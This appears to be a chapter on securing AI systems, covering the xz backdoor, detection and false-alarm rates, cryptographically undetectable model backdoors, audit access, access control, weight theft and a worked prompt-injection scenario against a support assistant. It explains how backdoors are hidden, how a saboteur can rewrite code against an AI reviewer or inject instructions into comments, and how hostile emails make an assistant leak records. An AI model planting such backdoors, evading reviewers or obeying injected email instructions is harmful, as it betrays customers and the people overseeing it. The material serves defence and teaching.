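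The code that activated the hidden files was in the release archives, which the maintainer prepares. Linux distributions, the organisations that assemble complete systems from many programs, often build from these archives. The archives normally include some generated build scripts that are absent from the repository, and Tan altered one of these scripts in the archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Collin confirms on the project's website (Tukaani, 2024) that the trigger code was never in the repository. A reviewer could therefore have read every commit and still missed the code that made the test files dangerous.

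Collin later went through each of Tan's commits and published his notes on Tukaani. The notes list many ordinary mistakes that he had found and fixed, including a memory leak and a limit that was off by one. But a full stop at the start of a line in a build file had got through, and it made the build software treat Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do, as unavailable. Collin also writes that he never reviewed one of the repository's directories, which held files for GitHub.

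Before an earlier release, 5.4.5, Collin noticed that Tan's archive recorded the wrong file owners and permissions. Tan would not admit to a simple mistake, so Collin compared the archive with one he had made himself. He found no other differences and let the release go ahead. That archive was clean, but the same comparison for version 5.6.0 might have exposed the altered script.

Andres Freund, a developer who says he is not a security researcher, found the backdoor by investigating a delay. Failed logins on his test system took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems. He traced both to xz and published his findings in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first backdoored release. The backdoor stayed inactive if it detected certain debugging tools,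 so he could easily have missed it. Most of the Linux versions that had adopted the new xz were still pre-release.

Debian, one of the affected distributions, went back to an older version of xz, and Arch Linux began building from the repository instead of the release archive. Collin took back control of the project's website, removed the malicious files and published clean releases on 29 May. He also removed support for the Linux feature that the backdoor had used to take control early in a program's start-up.

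Reviewers did not discover the planted change in any of these incidents. Review may still work often, because sabotage attempts that reviewers reject rarely become news. But reading more code would not have fixed the gaps in these cases. xAI and AWS needed to close the routes around review, for example by requiring a second person's approval. The xz project needed somebody other than Tan to produce the release from the reviewed code, and a reason to suspect test files that nobody could read.

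### Detection rates and false alarms

Two figures describe how well a reviewer, human or AI, finds planted changes. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of harmful changes that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless changes that they flag by mistake. If a share *b* of all changes is harmful, the chance that a flagged change really is harmful is

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

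Because sabotage is rare, a reviewer who catches most sabotage and seldom flags harmless changes can still raise far more false alarms than correct warnings. Suppose a project receives 10,000 changes a year and eight are malicious. Eight is the number of commits that Collin would have had to delete to remove the xz backdoor from the repository's history. The table shows three imaginary reviewers.

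| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Malicious changes flagged | Harmless changes flagged | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| 90% | 10% | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 7 | 10 | 42% |

The reviewer in the middle row finds almost twice as many malicious changes as the reviewer in the row above, but colleagues also have to investigate about 1,000 harmless changes, and they will probably start dismissing the warnings. A claim that an AI reviewer "finds 90% of backdoors" therefore means little without the reviewer's false-alarm rate.

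A detection rate measured on accidental mistakes may also overstate how often review catches planted ones. If the saboteur can use the same AI reviewer, they can privately submit the change and rewrite it in response to each warning until none appears. This gives them query access to the defence, similar to an outsider attacking a chatbot. This is harder to do with a human colleague, because repeatedly asking them to review the same backdoor would attract attention. The saboteur could also try prompt injection by putting instructions to the AI reviewer in the code or comments.

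One advantage of AI reviewers is that they can read every dependency of a program, including old, neglected ones that no employee would choose to spend a week on. In the OpenAI intrusion, Claude Opus 4.8 noticed missing security fixes in the forum's image library, and a defender could have asked for the same inspection.

### Reading code and reading a model

A reviewer who reads "require approval for refunds above $50" can see what the rule does and ask why someone wants to change it. A model's weights contain no such rules in readable form. If a developer replaces one weights file with another, the reviewer can see that billions of numbers have changed but can't tell from them how the model will now treat a refund request.

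A model can contain a planted weakness even if the code that trained and runs it has no faults. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, without changing any code, and someone with access to the weights file can replace it directly. Reviewing the training code is still worthwhile because it could contain sabotage, but the reviewer learns only how the developer was supposed to produce the model.

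Developers test models by giving them inputs and checking the outputs, but these tests cover very little of what a model could receive. Each brightness value in a colour photograph usually has 256 possible levels, so the number of possible 224-by-224-pixel photographs has more than 362,000 digits. Testers can check ordinary photographs and some suspicious ones, but a saboteur only needs to choose a trigger for the weakness that testers are unlikely to try.

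### A backdoor that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a saboteur can make a planted weakness practically impossible to find. They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing the application slightly, and it sells this service to applicants.

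The construction uses digital signatures, which people normally use to prove who approved a message. The signer produces signatures with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check them. Producing a valid signature for a new message without the private key would take an impossible amount of computing.

Let *h* be the honest classifier, which answers +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. The saboteur adds a check that treats one part of the input, *m*, as a message and another part, *s*, as its signature:

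- if *s* is a valid signature for *m*, the backdoored classifier gives −*h*(*x*), the opposite of the honest answer;
- otherwise it gives *h*(*x*).

The signature can be almost invisible. A common type is 512 bits long, so the key holder could store one in the last bit of each of 512 brightness values in a photograph. Each value would change by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. The rest of the photograph would be the signed message. A short loan form might not have enough room for a signature, but a long one with scanned documents would.

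Ordinary inputs don't contain valid signatures, so the backdoored classifier is as accurate as the honest one. Random testing is also very unlikely to find the backdoor. If one random signature in 2¹²⁸ were valid, someone trying a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try that many. Even a tester who could query both classifiers couldn't feasibly find an input on which they differ.

Someone who sees examples of the backdoor in use still can't use it themselves. An applicant who buys an altered application gets a signature that works only for that application, and changing the name or the amount makes the signature invalid. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. By contrast, anyone who learns an ordinary trigger, such as a secret word, can use it as often as they like.

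The saboteur can add the check to any existing classifier without seeing its training data, so an employee or supplier who provides the finished model would need to know very little about how someone else trained it. The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure, and that the tester has realistic computing power and can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone who can read the classifier's code or weights might recognise the part that checks signatures.

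### When the tester can read the model

Goldwasser and colleagues also have a stronger result, in which the tester has the architecture, weights and training data and still can't detect the backdoor. They prove it only for particular types of simple model. One type uses random Fourier features, where each feature of an input *x* has the form

cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*))

For each feature, the training program chooses a random list of numbers *g* and a random number *b*. The expression *g*·*x* means multiplying each number in *g* by the matching number in *x* and adding the results. The program then uses the data to learn how much weight to give each feature. The classifier's answer is the sign of the weighted sum of the features.

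A saboteur can run this program exactly as instructed, on the correct data, and tamper only with the random numbers. Suppose they choose a secret small change *s*, and pick every *g* so that *g*·*s* is a whole number plus a half. Adding *s* to an input then moves each cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign:

cos(2π(*g*·(*x* + *s*) + *b*)) = −cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*))

If every feature changes sign, so does their weighted sum, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. A tester who knew *s* could check for this pattern in seconds. But the saboteur adds some random noise to hide it, so to anyone who doesn't know *s*, the numbers look like untampered random numbers, even if the saboteur hands them over for inspection. Telling them apart would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

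A similar construction works for neural networks with random features and a single hidden layer, under a different assumption: that sparse patterns in random data are hard to find. Neither proof covers the much deeper networks behind current language models. The signature construction applies to any classifier, but it protects the saboteur only from testers who can't look inside the classifier.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted by poisoning data probably leave traces that existing tools can find. Khilar's tests on small language models fit that view, since his method caught the ordinary backdoors but missed those whose maker had prepared for it. A clean result from a detector is therefore reassuring only if the saboteur was careless or didn't know about the detector.

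### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A model's owner can try to stop a backdoor from working even if nobody can reliably detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider several ways to do this, including checking the training itself. The company that trains the model could supply a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. A saboteur might tamper with only the random numbers used in training, so the customer would also have to supply those numbers or get them from a group of servers, at least one of which is honest. Producing the proof takes much more computing than the training does. The method also doesn't suit a customer who hires the company for its expertise and has no agreed training program to check.

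The owner could instead train the model a little more, hoping that new examples disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a saboteur can build the signature backdoor to survive this. It works differently from the backdoors learned from poisoned text, which further training sometimes weakened.

Adding random noise to each input before it reaches the classifier is more promising against backdoors that rely on signatures, because changing even one bit of a signature normally makes it invalid. However, the owner has to know roughly how large the saboteur's changes to an input could be. A saboteur who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to tolerate it. Adding enough noise to defeat every backdoor might make the classifier useless for ordinary inputs.

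In 2024 Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, working with two other researchers, proposed another approach that works without access to the model's code or weights. It relies on regularities in the correct answers. Suppose the correct value is a sum of fixed multiples of the inputs, such as $3 for every kilogram plus $2 for every kilometre. Then for any random shift *r*,

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

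The owner can run the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*, then subtract the second result from the first. The model never receives *x*, the input that contains the saboteur's hidden trigger. The owner can repeat this with other values of *r* in case the model makes an occasional mistake. The method also extends to some more complicated formulas. But nobody knows a formula of this kind for whether a photograph shows a cat or a customer deserves a refund, so the method can't yet clean the models that most companies would worry about.

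### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor who wants to find planted weaknesses faces the same limits as the bank. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that the outside audits of leading AI systems known at the time had mostly relied on sending inputs and reading outputs. They compare this with judging a program without reading or changing its source code. Their classification of access shows what each level adds:

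| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Run test questions, try attacks by hand, transfer attacks from other models, search for attacks automatically |
| Grey-box, for example with output probabilities | Also use the probabilities to guide attacks |
| "De facto white-box" | Also use gradients, study the model's internal activity and train it further, but not copy the weights |
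| White-box | All of the above, and copy the weights |
| "Outside-the-box" | Examine training data, source code, development methods, documents and the developer's own test results |

The last row is separate from the others because an auditor could have the weights but not the documents, or have the documents but be unable to query the model.

With only black-box access, auditors have to guess which inputs matter, so they tend to miss failures that ordinary tests don't trigger, including backdoors. They also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If the appliance company's assistant refuses to reveal an address, a filter may have blocked a reply that contained it. Someone who reworded the request to avoid the filter would then get the address. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying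 fault.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box audits. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the auditor can see how the actual system behaves. Source code or a description of the training data can't show that by itself. The paper also notes that limiting auditors to black-box access reduces some of the risks of deeper access. For example, an auditor who can copy the weights could steal or lose them.

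That risk is a reason to control auditors' access, and Casper and colleagues think this is possible. An auditor with de facto white-box access sends instructions to the developer's computers, which run the analysis and return results without releasing the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room or sign contracts like those used for audits in other industries. These arrangements protect the developer's secrets fairly well, but none would expose a backdoor like the one Goldwasser and colleagues hid in random numbers. To expose one, the auditor would have to be involved before training began.

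Auditors need more access than attackers partly because an auditor has to find every serious weakness, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose a system has 20 serious weaknesses, and a person finds each one independently with probability *p*. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰, and the chance of finding them all is *p*²⁰. An attacker with a 10% chance of finding each weakness therefore has an 88% chance of finding at least one, while an auditor with a 90% chance of finding each has only a 12% chance of finding them all.

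Real weaknesses are not independent, and an attacker who finds one may still be unable to use it. An auditor can make a system safer without finding every weakness, for example by recommending that the email tool send messages only to the address on a customer's account. But to recommend that, the auditor has to know that the email tool exists and what it can do, while the outsider who emails the support address may need only a lucky guess.

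## What does access control prevent, and what does it leave open?

Access control restricts what each person or program may read, alter or use. For example, an email tool might be able to write only to the address on a customer's account. The software that enforces such a rule only has to check whether an account may take an action, not work out whether the action is harmful, as a code reviewer must. It can therefore stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but it can't stop a person or program from misusing access they are supposed to have.

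### Five ways to restrict access

Access controls mostly affect two of the four conditions for exploiting a weakness. They keep the attacker's input from reaching the weak part, or they remove the effect the attacker wants.

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access its task requires. It blocks an attacker's input when the attacker has no route to the weak part, and it reduces the effect when the attacker takes over a program that can't do much. The build token stolen in the Amazon Q attack had more access than its task required. The main drawback is that somebody has to keep revising the permissions as people change jobs and programs gain functions, and an employee who lacks a permission has to wait for it.

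Separation of duties divides a job so that nobody can complete it alone. At the appliance company, the engineer who changes the email tool would not also release the new version. A saboteur could still write a harmful change but couldn't release it, so the change would have no effect. The xz project lacked this protection because Jia Tan both wrote and released changes. A company with three engineers may not have enough people to divide every job.

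Two-person approval requires a second person to agree to a particular action, such as copying a model's weights or paying a refund above $500. It stops an attacker from carrying out that action, provided that the second person understands the request and isn't helping the attacker. Every request takes up a colleague's time, so companies usually reserve this control for rare and serious actions.

Short-lived credentials are passwords, keys or tokens that soon expire. A stolen one works until it expires. Someone who copies a credential at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left to use it, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 45 days for a 90-day token. A program can copy a lot of files in 30 minutes, and an attacker who still controls the machine that receives the tokens can steal the next one.

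Isolation limits the effect of a break-in by keeping systems apart, so that control of one gives no way into another. The Hacktron intrusion could spread beyond OpenAI's forum because this isolation was missing. Isolation can also block the input an attack needs. The bit-flip attack, for example, requires a program that shares memory with the victim's model, so a company can prevent it by not running anyone else's programs on that hardware. But an assistant completely isolated from the order records can't tell a customer when their oven will arrive.

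None of these controls prevents an attacker from learning that a weakness exists. They also do little to hide whether an attempt worked. To hide that, an operator has to limit queries or reveal less in each reply.

### What companies allowed in 2023

Researchers often assume an attacker has a certain kind of access without knowing how many real systems allow it. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Each respondent described one project between April and July 2023.

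About a third of respondents (32.8%) said third parties could send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Another 25.1% said third parties had no access to the inputs, outputs, training data or weights, and 7.4% said they could send inputs but not see the outputs. Only 1.8% allowed access to all four. A quarter of respondents skipped at least one of the four questions, so these figures may be somewhat low.

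Survey respondents also reported how many queries a third party could send. The table compares their answers with the number of queries that published attacks needed. Grosse and colleagues took the attack figures from two earlier reviews, one on attacks that make a classifier give wrong answers and one on attacks that copy a model.

| Queries | Respondents who allowed this many | Papers on fooling a classifier | Papers on copying a model |
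|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Most of the attacks needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, a range that few respondents chose as their limit. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. The mismatch between attacks and limits is smaller than it looks, because a system with no limit allows enough queries for every attack in the table. About 24% of the respondents' systems would have allowed enough queries for an attack that takes 1,000, and about 17% for one that takes more than 100,000.

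Researchers also tended to assume that attackers had a lot of access to training data. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, they assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of it. In the survey, 71.6% of respondents said that third parties couldn't access their training data at all. But at least 42% of those respondents took some of the data from public sources, where a stranger might have altered it before the company collected it.

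Souly and colleagues later found that a few hundred documents were enough for a simple backdoor, so even a small share of public text is worrying. A company that takes 1% of its text from the web may be exposed, although most older papers assumed that an attacker needed at least ten times as much.

The survey probably understates what a customer could do. It grouped a company's clients with its employees, so its figures for third parties describe access that anyone could get. It also covered access to models and data, but not what a model could do with connected tools. Fewer companies had assistants that could send email in 2023, and a similar survey today would need to cover that.

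Respondents who knew more about AI security did not work on systems with noticeably tighter access, which should worry managers who rely on training courses.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, covers the narrower problem of preventing theft of the most advanced models' weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. Some are cheap; a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

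Weights are attractive to a thief because running a model costs far less than training it and requires little further knowledge. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief needs computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights. They don't need the training data or the developer's methods.

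The report sorts attackers into five categories by their resources and skill, and matches each to a security level that should usually stop them. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The first four are:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Least privilege, a second login check, records of who accessed sensitive files |
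| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by more than one person for sensitive access, limits on queries from one account |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage for weights, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |

Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable state institutions. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, now in its first revision, tries to turn that goal into requirements for data centres.

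RAND puts a single disgruntled engineer in the same category on this scale as a famous criminal gang, because it judges that defending against either takes a similar investment. SL2 doesn't cover insiders at all, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 reduces the risk by giving fewer people access to the weights and requiring them to work through software that can't easily copy the file.

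The size of a model's weights also makes them harder to steal. If the weights take up one terabyte and the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying them out would take more than 11 days, which gives the developer time to notice. A two-megabyte design document could leave in two seconds, so this kind of limit gives documents almost no protection.

In 2024 RAND noted that AI companies' own safety policies had not yet set out concrete plans for security. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave more detail, saying that its new protections were aimed mainly at non-state attackers and included two-person approval for access to the weights. Its policy at the time did not cover sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic promised less protection than SL3 does. Outsiders can also do little to check any developer's claims about its own security.

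### An engineer with ordinary access

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and helped write the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), his job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the data centres' hardware, the software that managed it, and the AI models and applications it supported. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account. He was also arranging to join one Chinese technology company and founding another.

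A former Google engineer didn't need to defeat the access controls on the files he took, because they allowed him to read the files. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he "abused his privileged access" and took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips, its network hardware and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The charges concerned this technical information, not the theft of a model's weights.

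A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that the judge later threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

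Google had many of the usual controls, according to the indictment, including two-step login, checks on each device, software that monitored some file transfers, and a rule that only employees whose duties related to the trade secrets could open them. Ding's lawyers disputed how strict these controls were. They claimed that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026) and argued that some documents carried no confidentiality notice (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026).

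The verdict doesn't settle that dispute, because the law requires only that a company take reasonable measures to protect a secret, which is a much lower standard than least privilege. If the lawyers' figure was right, Google could have excluded a great many people who didn't need the documents. That would have reduced the number of possible thieves, but it might not have excluded Ding, whose work covered much of the same subject.

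Two-person approval would have been hard to apply here because engineers consult internal documents all day and would get little done if they needed a colleague's consent for each one. Google instead relied partly on detecting suspicious transfers, but according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, Ding copied the files in a way that avoided Google's automatic checks.

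Google did detect another upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. Google had kept records of his earlier network activity, but its staff searched them only after learning this. They found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old.

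Technical knowledge is harder to protect than weights for another reason. RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that someone can pass some of it on in a short conversation.

### When every access rule is followed

RAND's levels deal with theft, so they leave out both misuse of a model through its normal interface and prompt injections that don't cause a computer to run code. A developer could keep its weights perfectly safe and still supply a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

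The appliance company's mailbox accepts messages from anyone, so such an email would reach the software, which would pass it to the model as its programmers intended. The model could then retrieve order records from the database because its account has permission to read them. It could send those records in a reply because the email tool is allowed to do so. The stranger would then receive the records even though every access check had worked correctly.

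The checks fail because they verify who makes a request, not whose wishes it serves. The outsider isn't allowed to read orders, but the model is, and the outsider's text can influence the model. Computer scientists call a program that has authority from one party and takes instructions from another a "confused deputy". Copilot was a confused deputy in the EchoLeak attack.

Older programs can also be confused deputies, but programmers can usually fix them by keeping instructions separate from data. A language model, however, receives both as text. Ordinary customers' emails contain requests too, and the assistant would be useless if it ignored them all. A filter therefore has to classify requests as hostile or harmless, and it will sometimes misclassify them.

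Limiting the model's permissions helps because it doesn't depend on that judgement. Let *A* be the set of actions that the software allows while the model handles a particular message. Hostile text can change which action the model chooses, but the choice has to come from *A*, so

harm from one action ≤ the greatest harm that any action in *A* can do

If the model can't reach the order records, it can't disclose them, however many hostile emails arrive. This holds for any wording, including wording that no filter would recognise. Suppose the company relies instead on a filter that stops 99% of hostile emails. If each email has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

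The software around the model has to enforce the limit. A line in the system prompt telling the model not to look up orders removes nothing from *A*, because the model could still request them and the database would still return them. The limit also fails if a bug in the software lets the model get around it.

Programmers also have to consider combinations of actions. Reading a customer's record is harmless if the model can't send it to anyone else, and so is emailing a new address if the model hasn't read any private data. Together, the two actions can leak a record. The software could allow either action but block emails to new addresses once the model has read private data. This is less restrictive than removing both functions, though it will inconvenience honest customers who have just changed their email address.

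No such rule can make *A* harmless if the job itself involves risk. An assistant whose job includes issuing refunds needs permission to issue them, so hostile text might get it to issue an undeserved one. The operator can limit the losses by capping the size of each refund and the number issued in a day.

### The support assistant, one control at a time

Suppose an outsider wants customers' personal details and has discovered that the appliance company's assistant obeys instructions in emails. The outsider can email the assistant and see from its replies what worked. At the start, the software lets the model search every customer's order records and the internal notes, and the email tool can send to any address.

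The table shows what happens over 30 days as the company adds controls. All the numbers are invented. The outsider sends 200 emails a day, and the model follows the instructions in 5% of them. Each of those emails produces one harmful message, which at first contains the records of 20 customers whose details haven't leaked before.

| Controls in place | Harmful messages sent | Customers whose records leak |
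|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 6,000 |
| Secret system prompt | 150 | 3,000 |
| The above, plus query limits | 38 | 750 |
| The above, plus restricted document access | 38 | 0 |
| The above, plus human approval before sending | 4 | 0 |

**Secrecy of the system prompt.** The table halves the outsider's success rate when the prompt is hidden, but this assumption may overstate the benefit. The outsider already knows the important fact and can learn some of the rest from the model, because its input describes the tools. Secrecy slows them down, but they can still obtain everything they could before. It has very little downside for the company, although it keeps customers and outside researchers from pointing out mistakes in the prompt.

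**Query limits.** The company now lets each email address send five messages a day. The outsider uses ten addresses and gets 50 attempts a day instead of 200. The limit protects a large collection of records better than it protects any one person. At a success rate of 2.5%, the chance of at least one success on the first day is 1 − 0.975⁵⁰, or about 72%, so an outsider who wants one particular customer's home address may get it that day.

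The limit on each address also slows an attack, which gives the staff longer to notice strange emails. An attacker who gets fewer replies learns less about which wording works. But a customer with a complicated problem may reach the limit while trying to send photographs of a broken dishwasher. The company could limit the whole mailbox instead, but then the attacker could use up the allowance and shut out everyone else.

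With restricted document access, the software checks who is asking before it gives the model any private material. A logged-in customer's question brings up only that customer's orders, and a stranger's email brings up only the public repair manuals. The model follows the outsider's instructions as often as before, but it has no private records to send. Even an email that perfectly imitates a manager's request gets none, if the software relies on the login and not on the name or address in the email, which a sender can forge.

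The outsider can still have the assistant send messages from the company's real address. A false safety notice asking for card details would look convincing, and the outsider could have it sent to any address they already had. They could also get hostile text into somebody else's conversation. If a customer uploads a suspicious message from the outsider and asks whether it is genuine, the model reads the outsider's instructions while it has that customer's records, and it might send those records to the outsider.

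This control requires programmers to connect the assistant to the login system, sort the documents by who may see them, and keep the sorting up to date. Some customers will have to log in for answers they used to get by email. The company also loses some useful answers because the assistant can no longer compare a fault in one customer's order with similar faults in other people's orders.

**Human approval before sending** means that an employee reads every message before it goes out. If the employee stops 90% of the harmful ones, as the table's figures assume, about four a month still get through. The employee would probably catch the false safety notice because it looks nothing like a normal reply. The employee might miss slightly wrong repair instructions sent to a real customer, because finding the error would require checking the manual.

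Approval takes the most work of the four controls. If the assistant sends 1,000 messages a day and an employee spends 30 seconds reading each one, the work takes more than eight hours a day, and customers who write at night wait until morning. The employee will also see about one harmful message for every 800 harmless ones, so their attention is likely to drift. The company could require approval only for messages to addresses that aren't on a customer's account. If there are 50 of these a day, reviewing them takes 25 minutes, and the employee has a reason to read each one carefully.

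The approver sees only what the assistant tries to send. If the assistant can also change an order, save a note for later conversations or load an image from an outside website, it can do harm before anyone reads the reply. The company would have to limit each of those actions too, so somebody has to know the assistant can perform them.
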